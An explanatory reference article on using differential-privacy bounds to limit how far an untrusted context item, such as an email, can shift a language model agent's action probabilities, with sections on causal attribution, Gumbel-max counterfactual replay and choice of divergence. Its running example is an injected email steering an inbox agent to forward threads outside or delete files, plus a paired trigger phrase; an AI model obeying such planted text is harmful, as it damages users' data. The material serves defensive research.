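# Bounding how far an item in the context can shift a language model agent's output distribution

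## What does it mean to bound the influence of something in a model's context?

A language model agent is a program in which a language model reads text and chooses actions, such as sending a message or running a command. Some of that text comes from people nobody has vetted. An influence bound is a guaranteed limit on how far one piece of that text can shift the probabilities of the agent's possible next actions. The mathematics comes from differential privacy, which computer scientists first developed for publishing statistics about confidential records.

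Suppose a user asks an office agent to clear an inbox. The agent opens an email from a supplier and then does one of four things. If we restart it many times from exactly this point, it will not always do the same thing. The probabilities below are invented to illustrate the kind of comparison an influence bound involves.

| Action | Probability with a blank placeholder in place of the email | Probability with the email | Ratio |
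|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the thread | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Draft a reply | 0.37 | 0.59 | 1.6 |
| Forward the thread to an outside address | 0.02 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Delete a shared file | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3 |

The email makes forwarding four times as likely. But on any run where the agent forwards the thread, it might have done so without the email. A designer can try to cap the ratios, which are well defined even when the blame for a single action is not.

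### Sampling, context and context items

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. It gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z_v, called a logit. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, give the usual rule, in which x stands for the text so far and T is a setting called the temperature:

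Pr(y | x) = exp(z_y / T) / Σ_v exp(z_v / T)

The new token is added to the text and the cycle repeats. An action is a string of tokens that names a tool and its arguments, so the probability that the agent deletes the file is the total probability of all strings that express that command. A whole run, with its tokens, actions and observations, is called a rollout. The inbox case is a single step in a rollout.

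As T approaches zero, the draw stops being random and the model always takes the highest-scoring token. The email then either leaves the choice unchanged or raises some token's probability from 0 to 1, and no finite factor can bound that increase. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024) exclude this "greedy" decoding from their measure of context influence in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*. For T above zero, Yang and Zhu (2026) show in *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* that if a change of input moves no logit by more than Δ, it changes no token's probability by more than a factor of e^(2Δ/T). One Δ comes from the token's own score and the other from the sum in the denominator. But nothing in an ordinary model keeps Δ small, so a useful bound usually requires an added mechanism.

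The context is everything the model receives before it writes. According to Thareja and colleagues, it usually includes the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's queries, the model's earlier responses and any data from tools or databases. *CausalArmor* (2026), a paper on defending agents against planted instructions, separates the trusted parts of the context from untrusted spans, and its implementation treats each tool result as one span. It also distinguishes privileged tools, which write, send or execute, from tools that only search or read. In the inbox case, the email is an untrusted span, and forwarding and deleting are the privileged actions.

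A context item is a marked part of the input whose influence we want to bound. Two contexts are neighbouring if they differ only in that item. The baseline is the same system's output distribution when the item is removed or replaced by a neutral placeholder. Thareja and colleagues replace the text with a run of underscore tokens of the same length, so that the two contexts can't be told apart by length.

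The designer has to decide where one item ends and the next begins, because the text itself doesn't determine this. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) makes this a central objection to differential privacy for prompts, arguing that language has no universal unit of sensitive information and that deleting single words rarely hides what the surrounding words imply. The objection is weaker for an agent's inbox, where an email or a tool result has clear boundaries and a known source, but it still applies because a later message may quote an earlier one.

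### The definition

Write M for the system, C and C′ for two neighbouring contexts, and S for an event, meaning any set of possible outputs. The system satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every event,

Pr[M(C) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(C′) ∈ S] + δ

The probability of any event under one context is at most e^ε times its probability under the neighbouring context, plus δ. The condition also holds with C and C′ swapped, so it limits how much the item can raise or lower the probability of any event.

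For the invented inbox figures, the largest ratio is 4, so the two distributions satisfy the inequality with ε = ln 4 ≈ 1.39 and δ = 0. They also satisfy it with a smaller ε if δ is large enough to cover the excess. At ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, the multiplier is 2, which limits the probability of forwarding to 0.04 and of deletion to 0.02. The actual probabilities exceed these limits by 0.04 and 0.01, so δ must be at least the sum, 0.05.

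That calculation covers one email, but a guarantee has to cover every email anyone could send, in every surrounding context. This is the hard part of the definition to meet, but without it the bound would be of little use against an adversary, who will look for the email with the largest ratio.

It also matters whether the bound covers events, meaning sets of outputs, or only single tokens. Yang and Zhu define privacy for a whole message over sets of outputs, but their token-level version covers one token at a time. When δ = 0, the two forms agree, because a ratio bound that holds for each token's probability also holds for any sum of those probabilities. When δ is above zero, the one-token form is weaker. If a thousand different tokens could start a harmful event, δ might be added a thousand times to the bound on that event's probability.

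Under this definition, a harmful event that has probability p without the item has probability at most e^ε·p + δ with it. The next table assumes δ = 0 and an event that happens once in a thousand runs without the item.

| ε | e^ε | Ceiling on an event with baseline probability 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.0027 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.148 |
| 16 | about 8.9 million | practically 1 |

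At ε = 16, the bound constrains only events whose baseline probability is around one in nine million or less. In *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google, Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023) report that analysts usually keep ε below 1 for simple statistics and relax it to about 10 in deep learning. But Thareja and colleagues report values from 16 to 66 for paraphrases of up to 900 tokens. The rules for adding up bounds over several outputs, called composition, determine how ε grows with the length of the output.

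Because the ceiling is a multiple of p, the bound keeps the agent safe only if its baseline behavior is already safe. For example, an agent that deletes files in one out of five runs without the email in its context is dangerous even if the email's influence is tightly bounded.

The allowance δ needs separate care. Ponomareva and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a system may use it. In the graceful one, a somewhat larger ε still holds when the stated one fails. In the catastrophic one, the system publishes someone's data outright with probability δ, and the equivalent for an agent would be to obey the email completely in that fraction of runs. For databases they repeat the standard advice to set δ far below one over the number of records. An agent's designer would more sensibly compare δ with the probability of the harm in question. Thareja and colleagues use δ = 0.001, and under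 an (ε, δ) statement with that value an action with a baseline of one in a million may rise to one in a thousand however small ε is. (Their method enforces a stricter condition, a Rényi divergence bound, from which they convert to ε and δ.)

Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, state the δ = 0 case in terms of expected values. For any non-negative quantity that depends on the outcome, adding or changing one input multiplies its expectation by at most e^ε. If the quantity is the money an agent's action loses, no email can multiply the expected loss by more than e^ε. Because the bound holds for any such quantity, the designer does not need to list the bad actions in advance or agree with anyone on how bad each one is.

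### Post-processing and the group rule

Later computation on the agent's output cannot weaken the bound as long as it does not use the item again. This property is called post-processing. If a deterministic program f processes the output, its result falls in a set S exactly when the output falls in the set of outputs that f maps into S. The inequality holds for every set of outputs, so it holds for this one. A program that makes its own random choices is an average over deterministic programs, and averaging preserves the inequality.

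For the inbox agent, this means that the bound on the model writing a forwarding command also applies to the mail server sending the thread and to anything an unrelated script does in response. An attacker can't loosen the bound by analyzing the output, however much computing power they have. But the bound doesn't cover anything downstream that reads the email again. If the agent reopens the message at its next step, it produces a second output from the same item, and that output needs its own bound.

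Under the group rule, if each of k items has a bound of ε with δ = 0, then together they can shift a probability by a factor of at most e^(kε). This follows from replacing the items with placeholders one at a time. Each replacement produces a neighbouring context and changes the probability by a factor of at most e^ε, and these factors multiply. Pai and Roth interpret the rule as robustness to collusion, in which a coalition of k participants has more influence than one, but only by a known amount. If an attacker sends the inbox agent five emails, each with a bound of ε = 1, their combined bound is the same as that of a single email with ε = 5, and an action that had a probability of one in a thousand may rise to about one in seven. The same combined bound applies if the designer sets ε = 1 per paragraph and the attacker writes five paragraphs.

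The guarantee weakens faster as the number of items grows when δ is above zero. Ponomareva and colleagues give (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) as the guarantee for k items. In their example, k = 20, ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ give a guarantee with ε = 40 and δ of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, so δ grows by a factor of more than 10¹⁸. They conclude that it may be better to protect the larger unit directly.

Comparing published values of ε can be misleading because papers define neighbouring inputs differently. Some count two inputs as neighbours when an item in one is missing from the other or replaced by a placeholder, while others count them as neighbours when one item is replaced by any other. If the output probabilities for every possible email are within a factor of e^ε of those for the placeholder, the same chaining shows that the probabilities for two different emails can differ by a factor of up to e^(2ε). Ponomareva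 and colleagues therefore describe a guarantee for replacement by any other item as roughly twice as strong as one for removal or a placeholder at the same ε.

### From database records to prompts

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced the definition in 2006, at first under the name ε-indistinguishability and without the δ. The later journal version, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017), describes a trusted curator who holds a database and answers questions about it with random noise added. For neighbouring databases, which differ in one person's data, the ratio between the probabilities of any transcript of answers must lie between e^−ε and e^ε.

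They illustrate what the definition permits with a smoker named Alice. An adversary may learn from a study that smoking is associated with lung disease, and infer that Alice is at risk. Differential privacy permits this because the adversary would have drawn the same conclusion if Alice had not taken part in the study. The same is true of an agent's context. If two emails carry the same instruction, the baseline for the first still contains the second, so a bound on the first email's influence does not limit the second's.

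The definition has since become a working standard. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy, and notes that the Census Bureau and large technology corporations have deployed it. Applying the definition to prompts took little new mathematics. *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models* (Wu, Panda and colleagues, 2023) treats the worked examples in a prompt as the records and the model's answering procedure as the curator's noisy algorithm. Yang and Zhu do the same for an agent, which they model as a random map from a prompt, a set of accessible records and the remaining context to a message.

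### Training data and context

Most work on differential privacy in machine learning protects a model's training data. Training is the randomized procedure, and the learned parameters are its output. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) names the two common units of protection, a single training example and all the data of one user. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, the guarantee extends to everything the trained model writes. It does not limit how far a new email can shift the model's output, because the email was not part of training and reaches the model directly.

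A bound on a context item does not limit the influence of what the model learned in training. Flemings and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that contains John Doe's address. If the model produces the address even after someone removes it from the prompt, the source must be the model's parameters, and comparing the output with the prompt would overstate what the context leaked. Comparing the output with a baseline separates the two sources, because what the model learned in training affects both the output and the baseline. Similarly, if the model acquired a habit of deleting files in training, that habit is already part of the baseline, and limiting the email's influence does not limit it.

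### Secrecy and steering

Such a bound can serve two different purposes. The first is to keep the item secret. Thareja and colleagues start from a hospital whose model answers patients' questions using other patients' notes. The notes are trustworthy but confidential, and the adversary reads the output. The second is to keep the item from steering the agent when an adversary has written it. Thareja and colleagues point out that their method also serves this purpose if the operator marks each retrieved passage from an untrusted source as an item to bound.

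The second use is older than language models. *Higher-Order Approximate Relational Refinement Types for Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* (2014), a paper on computer verification of auctions and similar procedures, observes that differential privacy "limits any individual's influence on the result". Pai and Roth survey economic designs that rely on this limit even when nobody needs privacy. For example, a bidder has little to gain by lying if their report can barely move the price.

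The same inequality serves both secrecy and protection against steering, but secrecy requires more of it. To keep an item secret, the inequality must hold for every event an outsider can observe, including harmless ones such as the choice of greeting. It must also limit decreases in probability as well as increases, since an outsider can learn from a conspicuous silence. Protection against steering only requires limiting increases in the probability of damaging actions, whether or not an outsider sees them. A system built only to prevent steering could therefore let an email freely shape the wording of a reply while tightly limiting how much the email can raise the probability of forwarding or deletion.

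Pai and Roth also note a drawback, which they credit to earlier work. A bidder whose report hardly affects the outcome has little to gain from lying, but also little to gain from telling the truth. For the inbox agent, an email that correctly identifies the shared file as a duplicate is subject to the same limit on the probability of deletion as an email from a saboteur.

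## Why not ask whether the item caused this particular action?

When an agent deletes a file, the file's owner will want to know whether an email in the agent's context caused the deletion. An influence bound only limits how far the email can shift the probability of deletion. If the agent samples its actions, even knowing the exact shift usually isn't enough to determine what it would have done on that particular run without the email.

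### One deletion and three answers

Suppose the agent deletes a shared file with probability 0.12 when an email is in its context and 0.10 when a placeholder replaces the email. On one run, the email is present and the agent deletes the file. We can't observe what the agent would have done on that run with the placeholder, so to decide whether the email made the difference, we need a rule for what it would have drawn from the other distribution. Such a rule is a coupling, which pairs random draws from two distributions without changing the probabilities within either one.

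The most natural rule uses the same random number with and without the email. Suppose the software draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and deletes the file if u is below the deletion probability, which is 0.12 with the email and 0.10 without it. The agent deleted the file, so u was below 0.12. Without the email, it would have kept the file only if u was between 0.10 and 0.12. Given that u was below 0.12, the chance of that is 0.02/0.12, or 1/6.

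We could instead draw a fresh random number for the run without the email. The agent then keeps the file with probability 0.90, whatever happened on the actual run.

The software might instead delete the file when u is below 0.12 if the email is present, and when u is above 0.90 if it is absent. This rule also gives both deletion probabilities correctly, though it looks contrived. No value of u leads to deletion in both cases, so the email certainly made the difference.

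| Coupling | Deletes in both runs | Deletes only with the email | Deletes only without it | Deletes in neither | Chance that the email made the difference, given the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, natural order | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.88 | 1/6 |
| Fresh number | 0.012 | 0.108 | 0.088 | 0.792 | 0.90 |
| Same number, opposite ends | 0 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 1 |

In every row, the total probability of deletion is 0.12 with the email and 0.10 without it. Restarting the agent a million times would not show which row is correct, because each restart shows what the agent does either with the email or without it, never both for the same draw.

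Epidemiologists met the same problem when courts asked how likely it was that an exposure had caused one person's illness. *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (Greenland and Robins, 1988) describes a hypothetical group of military personnel exposed to radiation from a nuclear test. Within 20 years, 24 of them develop leukemia, and 18 would have done so without the radiation. In one version, the radiation brings every case forward by five years, so it contributed to all 24 cases, even though only six of these people would have stayed free of leukemia for the full 20 years without it. In the other version, the radiation causes mutations in six people and does nothing to the rest, so it contributed to a quarter of the cases. A perfect comparison group would show six extra cases in both versions, so it can't be used to determine whether the probability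 that radiation contributed to a given person's leukemia is 0.25 or 1.

An email can change when an agent acts, for example by making it delete a file at the third step of a rollout instead of the ninth. Checking only whether the file is gone at the end would miss this change. A bound on the whole rollout covers it, because the bound limits how much the probability of any event can shift, including "deletes the file before the fifth step".

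### How much the probabilities do settle

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define the probability of necessity, or PN, as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Write p₁ for the probability of the outcome with the item and p₀ for its probability without it. Their bounds are

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

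Both bounds follow from the limits on q, the probability that the agent deletes the file in both of the paired runs. In terms of q, PN = 1 − q/p₁. The value of q is at most the smaller of p₁ and p₀, and at least the larger of 0 and p₁ + p₀ − 1. Substituting the largest possible q gives the lower bound on PN, and substituting the smallest gives the upper bound. For the deleted file, the bounds are 1/6 and 1.

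The formula requires that nothing else affecting the outcome also determines whether the item is present. This holds when a designer decides whether the agent sees the email or the placeholder. Tian and Pearl also prove that tightening the bounds requires further assumptions. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) makes such assumptions, using partial knowledge of the causal structure to exclude some of the possible couplings.

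One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the email never prevents a deletion. PN then equals its lower bound, 1 − p₀/p₁. But this assumption is doubtful, because an email that mentions the file might prompt the agent to delete it on some draws and to check it more carefully on others.

With δ = 0, the ratio p₁/p₀ is at most e^ε, so the lower bound on PN is at most 1 − e^−ε. This limit is about 0.10 for ε = 0.1, 0.63 for ε = 1 and 0.993 for ε = 5. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required an exposure to more than double the risk before they assign responsibility, which guarantees a PN above one half. If ε is below ln 2 ≈ 0.69, no email can meet that test for any action. The email could still have made the difference, because the upper bound on PN may be 1, but nobody could show from the probabilities alone that it was more likely than not to have done so.

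The per-action question has a firm answer when the baseline probability is close to zero. Suppose the agent's command contains a file path that appears only in the email, and the command has probability 0.02 with the email and 0.00001 without it. PN is then at least 0.9995. The ratio of the two probabilities is 2,000, so this can happen only if the system's ε is at least 7.6.

### When the item has no influence at all

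Now suppose that the agent deletes the file with probability 0.10 whether or not the email is there, and that all its other probabilities match too, so ε = 0. After a run that ended in deletion, we remove the email and run the agent again with fresh random numbers. It keeps the file 90% of the time, but it would do so just as often if we had left the email in. Someone who compared the two runs would probably blame the email for the deletion, even though any difference between them comes from the agent's own randomness.

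The Tian–Pearl bounds don't help here because they allow any PN from 0 to 1. Even a working program can have a PN of 1. For example, suppose an agent tosses a fair coin and deletes the file if the coin matches a bit in the email. The probability of deletion is one half whichever bit the email contains, but for any fixed toss, flipping the bit reverses the action. A sender who knows the toss can therefore decide whether the file is deleted. An influence bound thus depends on the agent's random numbers being independent of the item, and the operator has to keep them hidden from anyone who can write to the agent.

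Total variation avoids the choice of coupling. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event, so it is 0 for this agent and 0.02 for the earlier one. It also equals the smallest probability of disagreement that any coupling can achieve, a standard result that Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, explain with a short procedure:

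1. Draw an action from the distribution with the email. Call its probability p with the email and q without it.
2. Use the same action for the run without the email with probability min(1, q/p).
3. Otherwise, choose among the actions that are more probable without the email, in proportion to how much more probable they are.

The second run then has exactly the right distribution. Both runs produce a given action with probability min(p, q), which is as high as any coupling could make it, and these minimums add up to one minus the total variation. In the inbox example that opened this reference, the total variation is 0.30, so the best coupling makes the runs agree 70% of the time, compared with 40% for two independent runs. Because total variation is the lowest probability of disagreement that any coupling can achieve, two investigators who prefer different couplings will still compute the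 same number.

### A bound on a causal effect

Giving up the per-action question doesn't mean giving up on causation. Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, show that differential privacy limits the effect of an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to one input that leaves the other inputs alone. In Judea Pearl's notation, do(D = d) stands for setting the input D to the value d. Their condition is

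Pr[O = o | do(D = d)] ≤ e^ε · Pr[O = o | do(D = d′)]

for every output o, every pair of values d and d′, and every probability distribution over the inputs. They prove that this is equivalent to the usual definition with δ = 0. The quantity it limits is the risk ratio, which clinical researchers use to report how much a treatment changes the chance of an outcome.

Tschantz and colleagues use an example to show the difference between intervening and observing. Ada and her son Byron are considering joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's answer is associated with Byron's, so it may be associated with the survey's result more strongly than ε alone would allow. If an experimenter changes only Ada's answer, Byron's stays the same and ε limits the effect. If the experimenter could change Ada's genes before Byron's birth, both answers might change, and the effect could be twice as large.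 Replacing an email with a placeholder is like changing only Ada's answer. It doesn't undo the supplier's decision to write, which may also have put an invoice and a calendar entry into the agent's context.

The requirement to cover every distribution over the inputs matters for testing because one input may have an effect only when another has a particular value. Tschantz and colleagues describe an algorithm with two inputs that behaves differently only when both equal 2. If neither input equals 2 in practice, changing one at a time reveals no effect. Similarly, an agent might respond to a trigger phrase in an email only when a second phrase appears elsewhere in its context, so a test on ordinary inboxes would miss the trigger phrase's influence.

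Their model also differs from Pearl's usual ones in how it treats chance. Pearl normally puts all randomness into background variables, which keep their values when we ask what would have happened otherwise. Tschantz and colleagues let the algorithm remain random, so they never have to specify what a particular draw would have produced. This choice changes the result for the coin-tossing agent. The bit in the email affects every run if the toss is a background variable, but it has no effect, in agreement with ε = 0, if the toss is part of the agent's randomness.

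### Fixing the sampling noise

There is a good case for asking about a particular action. A structural causal model computes each variable from its causes and a noise term. Once we specify the noise and the function that uses it, the question has a definite answer, or at least a definite probability. To find it, we infer which noise values fit what happened, change the input and recompute the outcome.

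With more than two possible actions, reusing one random number isn't enough. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes whose probabilities change from 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. Outcome 2 occurred under the original probabilities. If the software lists the outcomes in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the same random number gives outcome 3 after the change. If it lists 4 before 3, the number gives outcome 4. Switching from outcome 2 to outcome 3 is strange, because outcome 3 became less probable while the probability of outcome 2 didn't change.

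To exclude such answers, Oberst and Sontag propose the Gumbel-max model. It adds independent Gumbel noise to the log-probability of each outcome and picks the outcome with the highest total, which reproduces the probabilities exactly. When the probabilities change but the noise stays fixed, another outcome can replace the observed one only if its probability has risen relative to the observed outcome's. They call this property counterfactual stability and prove that with two outcomes it implies monotonicity. The model therefore gives 1/6 for the deleted file. But Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data could distinguish this mechanism from others with the same probabilities.

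For the inbox example, a formula from Daliri and colleagues implies that two runs with the same Gumbel noise agree about 68.6% of the time, close to the best possible 70%. They also give a simple proof of an earlier result that no sampler using only shared random numbers can match the best coupling for every pair of distributions. For example, when the total variation is 0.5, any such sampler has some pair of distributions for which the two runs agree at most a third of the time, although a coupling designed for that pair would make them agree half the time.

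Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, apply the Gumbel-max model to text. Their software stores the state of the random number generator at each token, so it can recreate the same noise when the input changes. A rerun that begins partway through the output needs this stored state, because restarting from the original seed would use the random numbers at the wrong positions. They tested two open models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, on 2,000 prompts, changing one token in each response and regenerating the rest. The new text stayed closer to the original with the stored noise than with fresh noise.

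Small changes still had large effects. In one story, Captain Lyra found a golden island and ended up alone and full of regret. When Chatzi and colleagues changed her name to Maeve and kept the noise fixed, the story began the same way, but Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back.

This kind of replay is useful for debugging. Oberst and Sontag trained a treatment policy on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis and hid glucose levels and diabetes from it. Standard evaluation methods rated the policy above the simulated physicians, though it was worse. The counterfactual analysis was just as optimistic overall, but it picked out the 10% of patients who had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. Looking at such cases revealed that the policy stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. An engineer could likewise use stored noise to find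 the runs in which removing an email changes an agent's action, and then read those runs closely.

Software has an advantage over medicine here, because the sampler is a known program and the operator can record its noise. Even so, the answer depends on the sampler as well as the email. Two companies could serve the same model with identical probabilities but different samplers, and reach opposite conclusions about whether the email caused the same deletion. The result can also depend on details that are easy to overlook. Many systems speed up generation with a small model that drafts tokens for a larger one to check. Daliri and colleagues point out that, with the usual method, replacing the small model can change the output even when the larger model and the random seed stay the same.

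A token can also change its meaning between contexts. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. When estimating what the agent would have done if it had met a lion instead, token-level methods raise the probability of option 2, because the agent chose that token. But in the lion scene, option 2 means facing the lion. The paper's solution is to label each action by its meaning, such as cautious or bold, and run the counterfactual on the labels. This requires choosing the labels as well as the noise model.

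### Several steps

The per-action question is harder to answer in a rollout because once the agent acts differently, what it sees next also changes. Pona and colleagues separate the noise that helps determine which action the agent takes, given its prompt and the model's settings, from the noise that helps determine how the environment responds, and so what the agent's next prompt contains.

The operator can store the first kind of noise, since it comes from the agent's own sampler. The second kind comes from mail servers, websites and other people. Suppose that without the email, the agent would have first asked a colleague about the file. To replay that run, we would need the colleague's reply to a message they never received.

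The runs can also separate quickly. If the total variation is 0.02 at every step and we use the best coupling each time, the two runs have only about a 36% chance of still being identical after 50 steps. Once they separate, the stored noise for step 20 may help choose a file name in one run and a greeting in the other.

Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024) study this drift in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, using models where each action leads at random to a new state. As the imagined run moves away from the observed one, the observation may stop influencing it. The analysis then predicts what would happen on a typical run, while still appearing to describe this one. To prevent this, they allow only imagined runs that the observation still influences, which limits the alternatives an investigator can consider.

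The distributional question avoids this problem because we treat the whole rollout as one random output. We can run the agent many times with the email and many times without it, letting the environment's responses vary, and compare how often the file disappears.

### Responsibility for a single act

The owner of the deleted file may object that this changes the question. Oberst and Sontag note that in a malpractice case the patient has to show that the injury would not have happened "but for" the breach of care. Neither an influence bound nor total variation can show that a particular deletion would not have happened but for the item. The logarithm of the probability ratio for the action that occurred, here ln 1.2 ≈ 0.18, may help rank actions for investigation, but PN could still be anywhere between 1/6 and 1.

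I think the objection is right about single acts, but distributions support claims about many acts taken together. Over 1,000 runs with the email, we should expect 120 deletions instead of the 100 expected without it. A contract could make the sender pay for 20 deletions without anyone deciding which 20 they were. With δ = 0, the net excess is at most a share 1 − e^−ε of the deletions with the email present, so an insurer could cap the claim before any email arrives.

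Even a definite counterfactual would not always settle who is responsible. Greenland and Robins describe a soldier killed by a machine gun ten seconds before an artillery shell explodes in his trench. The bullet killed him, whether or not the shell would have. Similarly, if two emails ask an agent to delete the same file and it acts on the first, the file might still be deleted in a perfect replay without that email. An investigator would then need to know how the agent came to act, as well as what it would have done without the first email.

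## Which distance between distributions should be bounded, and against what baseline?

To limit an email's influence, a designer has to choose how to measure the distance between the agent's output distribution with the email and a baseline distribution. Four measures are common, and the same numerical limit protects very differently against a rare event depending on which one is used. The baseline matters just as much, because a bound only limits how far the email can move the agent from it.

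### Four distances

P is the output distribution with the item in the context, and Q is the baseline distribution. *Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) gives the formulas for max-divergence, Rényi divergence and KL divergence. Total variation is the measure from the previous section.

Max-divergence: D_∞(P‖Q) = max_x ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Rényi divergence of order α > 1: D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ_x Q(x) · (P(x) / Q(x))^α

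KL divergence: KL(P‖Q) = Σ_x P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

Total variation: TV(P, Q) = max_S (P(S) − Q(S))

Max-divergence depends only on the output with the largest ratio. Limiting it to ε in both directions is the same as differential privacy with δ = 0. KL divergence averages the log ratio over what the agent does when the item is present, so a huge ratio adds little if the output is rare. Rényi divergence raises each ratio to the power α before averaging, which gives large ratios more weight. It never decreases as α increases, going from KL divergence near α = 1 to max-divergence at infinity. Total variation ignores ratios, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.51 counts the same as a rise from 0 to 0.01.

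### A one-in-a-million event

Suppose that without the email, the agent wipes a shared drive once in a million runs, so the baseline probability q is 10⁻⁶. Let p be the probability with the email, and limit the distance to 0.082, a small value chosen arbitrarily. How large can p be?

We only need to consider two outcomes, because sorting outputs into "wipes the drive" and "doesn't" is post-processing, which can't increase any of these distances. An email that raised p and scaled down every other probability by the same factor would shift the full output distribution by exactly the two-outcome distance, so the ceilings below are attainable.

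Max-divergence requires ln(p/q) ≤ 0.082, so

p ≤ e^0.082 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 1.09 × 10⁻⁶

Rényi divergence of order 2 requires p²/q + (1 − p)²/(1 − q) ≤ e^0.082 ≈ 1.0855. The left side equals 1 + (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)), so

p ≤ q + √(0.0855 · q(1 − q)) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻⁴

Under KL divergence, p must satisfy p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ 0.082. This has no simple solution, so we test a value. At p = 0.01, the first term is 0.01 × ln 10,000 ≈ 0.0921 and the second is about −0.0099. Their sum is 0.0822, slightly over the limit, so the ceiling on p is just under 10⁻².

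Total variation requires p − q ≤ 0.082, so p can be about 0.082.

The same limit allows the probability of wiping the drive to rise by 9% under max-divergence and by a factor of 82,000 under total variation. KL divergence allows a large increase because it averages the log ratios, weighting each by how often the agent takes that action. At p = 0.01, the log ratio for wiping the drive is 9.2, but its weight is only 0.01.

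The same formulas give ceilings for more common events:

| Distance, limited to 0.082 | Baseline 10⁻⁶ | Baseline 10⁻³ | Baseline 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max-divergence | 1.09 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0011 | 0.54 |
| Rényi divergence, order 2 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.010 | 0.65 |
| KL divergence | 0.010 | 0.032 | 0.70 |
| Total variation | 0.082 | 0.083 | 0.58 |

For an event with a baseline probability of one half, total variation is stricter than KL divergence, so no single ranking of the four holds for every event. The strictness of a Rényi bound also depends heavily on its order. At order 10, a limit of 0.082 lets the probability of the one-in-a-million event rise only to about 4 × 10⁻⁶.

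I think max-divergence or a high-order Rényi divergence is the right distance to bound for a rare and irreversible action. A limit on total variation protects against such an action only if it is about as small as the tolerated probability. A limit of 10⁻⁵ would be small enough, but then the email could hardly affect whether the agent archives a thread or replies to it. KL divergence has a similar weakness. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, derive a bound on events from KL divergence, but only by assuming that the log ratio rarely strays far from its average, and an attacker would look for an email that breaks this assumption.

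Bounding max-divergence also has a drawback, since it limits the probability ratio for every output, however harmless. Mironov's standard example is a number published with Gaussian noise, where the max-divergence is infinite because the ratio keeps growing in the tails. The Rényi divergence of order α is at most α/(2σ²) if one record can change the number by at most 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ.

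### Direction

Except for total variation, these distances change when we swap P and Q. The calculation above used P‖Q, which limits how far the item can raise probabilities above the baseline. If we limit KL(Q‖P) to 0.082 instead, the drive-wiping probability can rise from one in a million to about 0.079. Rényi divergence and even max-divergence allow the same 0.079 in this direction. Q‖P allows this because it gives almost no weight to an output that is rare under the baseline and only requires that the agent keep doing most of what it did before.

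Limiting only P‖Q leaves a different gap, because an item can still eliminate an uncommon behavior. Suppose the agent asks the user for confirmation in 5% of baseline runs. An email could stop it from ever asking while raising every other probability by a factor of only 1/0.95 ≈ 1.053, which is within the 1.085 allowed by a max-divergence limit of 0.082. If some of those questions prevent accidents, the designer should limit both directions. Thareja and colleagues do this by bounding the larger of the two order-2 Rényi divergences.

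### What δ can hide

δ covers only the probability in excess of what the factor e^ε permits, so it can be smaller than the chance of seeing an output that breaks the ratio. People often read δ as that chance, which *Information Leakage Envelopes* (2026) points out is wrong. In the inbox example from the first section, ε = ln 2 requires δ = 0.05, but the agent either forwards or deletes in 11% of runs with the email, and both actions have ratios above 2. An (ε, δ) bound does limit larger violations, since the chance of an output with a ratio above e^(2ε) is at most δ/(1 − e^−ε), which is 0.10 here.

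A single pair (ε, δ) also leaves out information, because the same system satisfies many such pairs. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026) notes that whoever reports the guarantee can choose a larger δ to obtain a smaller ε. A pair with δ above zero also permits actions that the agent never takes without the email, so it can't rule out the catastrophic failure described in the first section. Any finite limit on max-divergence, Rényi divergence or KL divergence in the P‖Q direction rules out such actions.

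Designers who enforce a Rényi bound often convert it to (ε, δ) so that others can compare it. Mironov proves that a Rényi bound of ρ at order α implies, for any δ between 0 and 1,

ε = ρ + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1)

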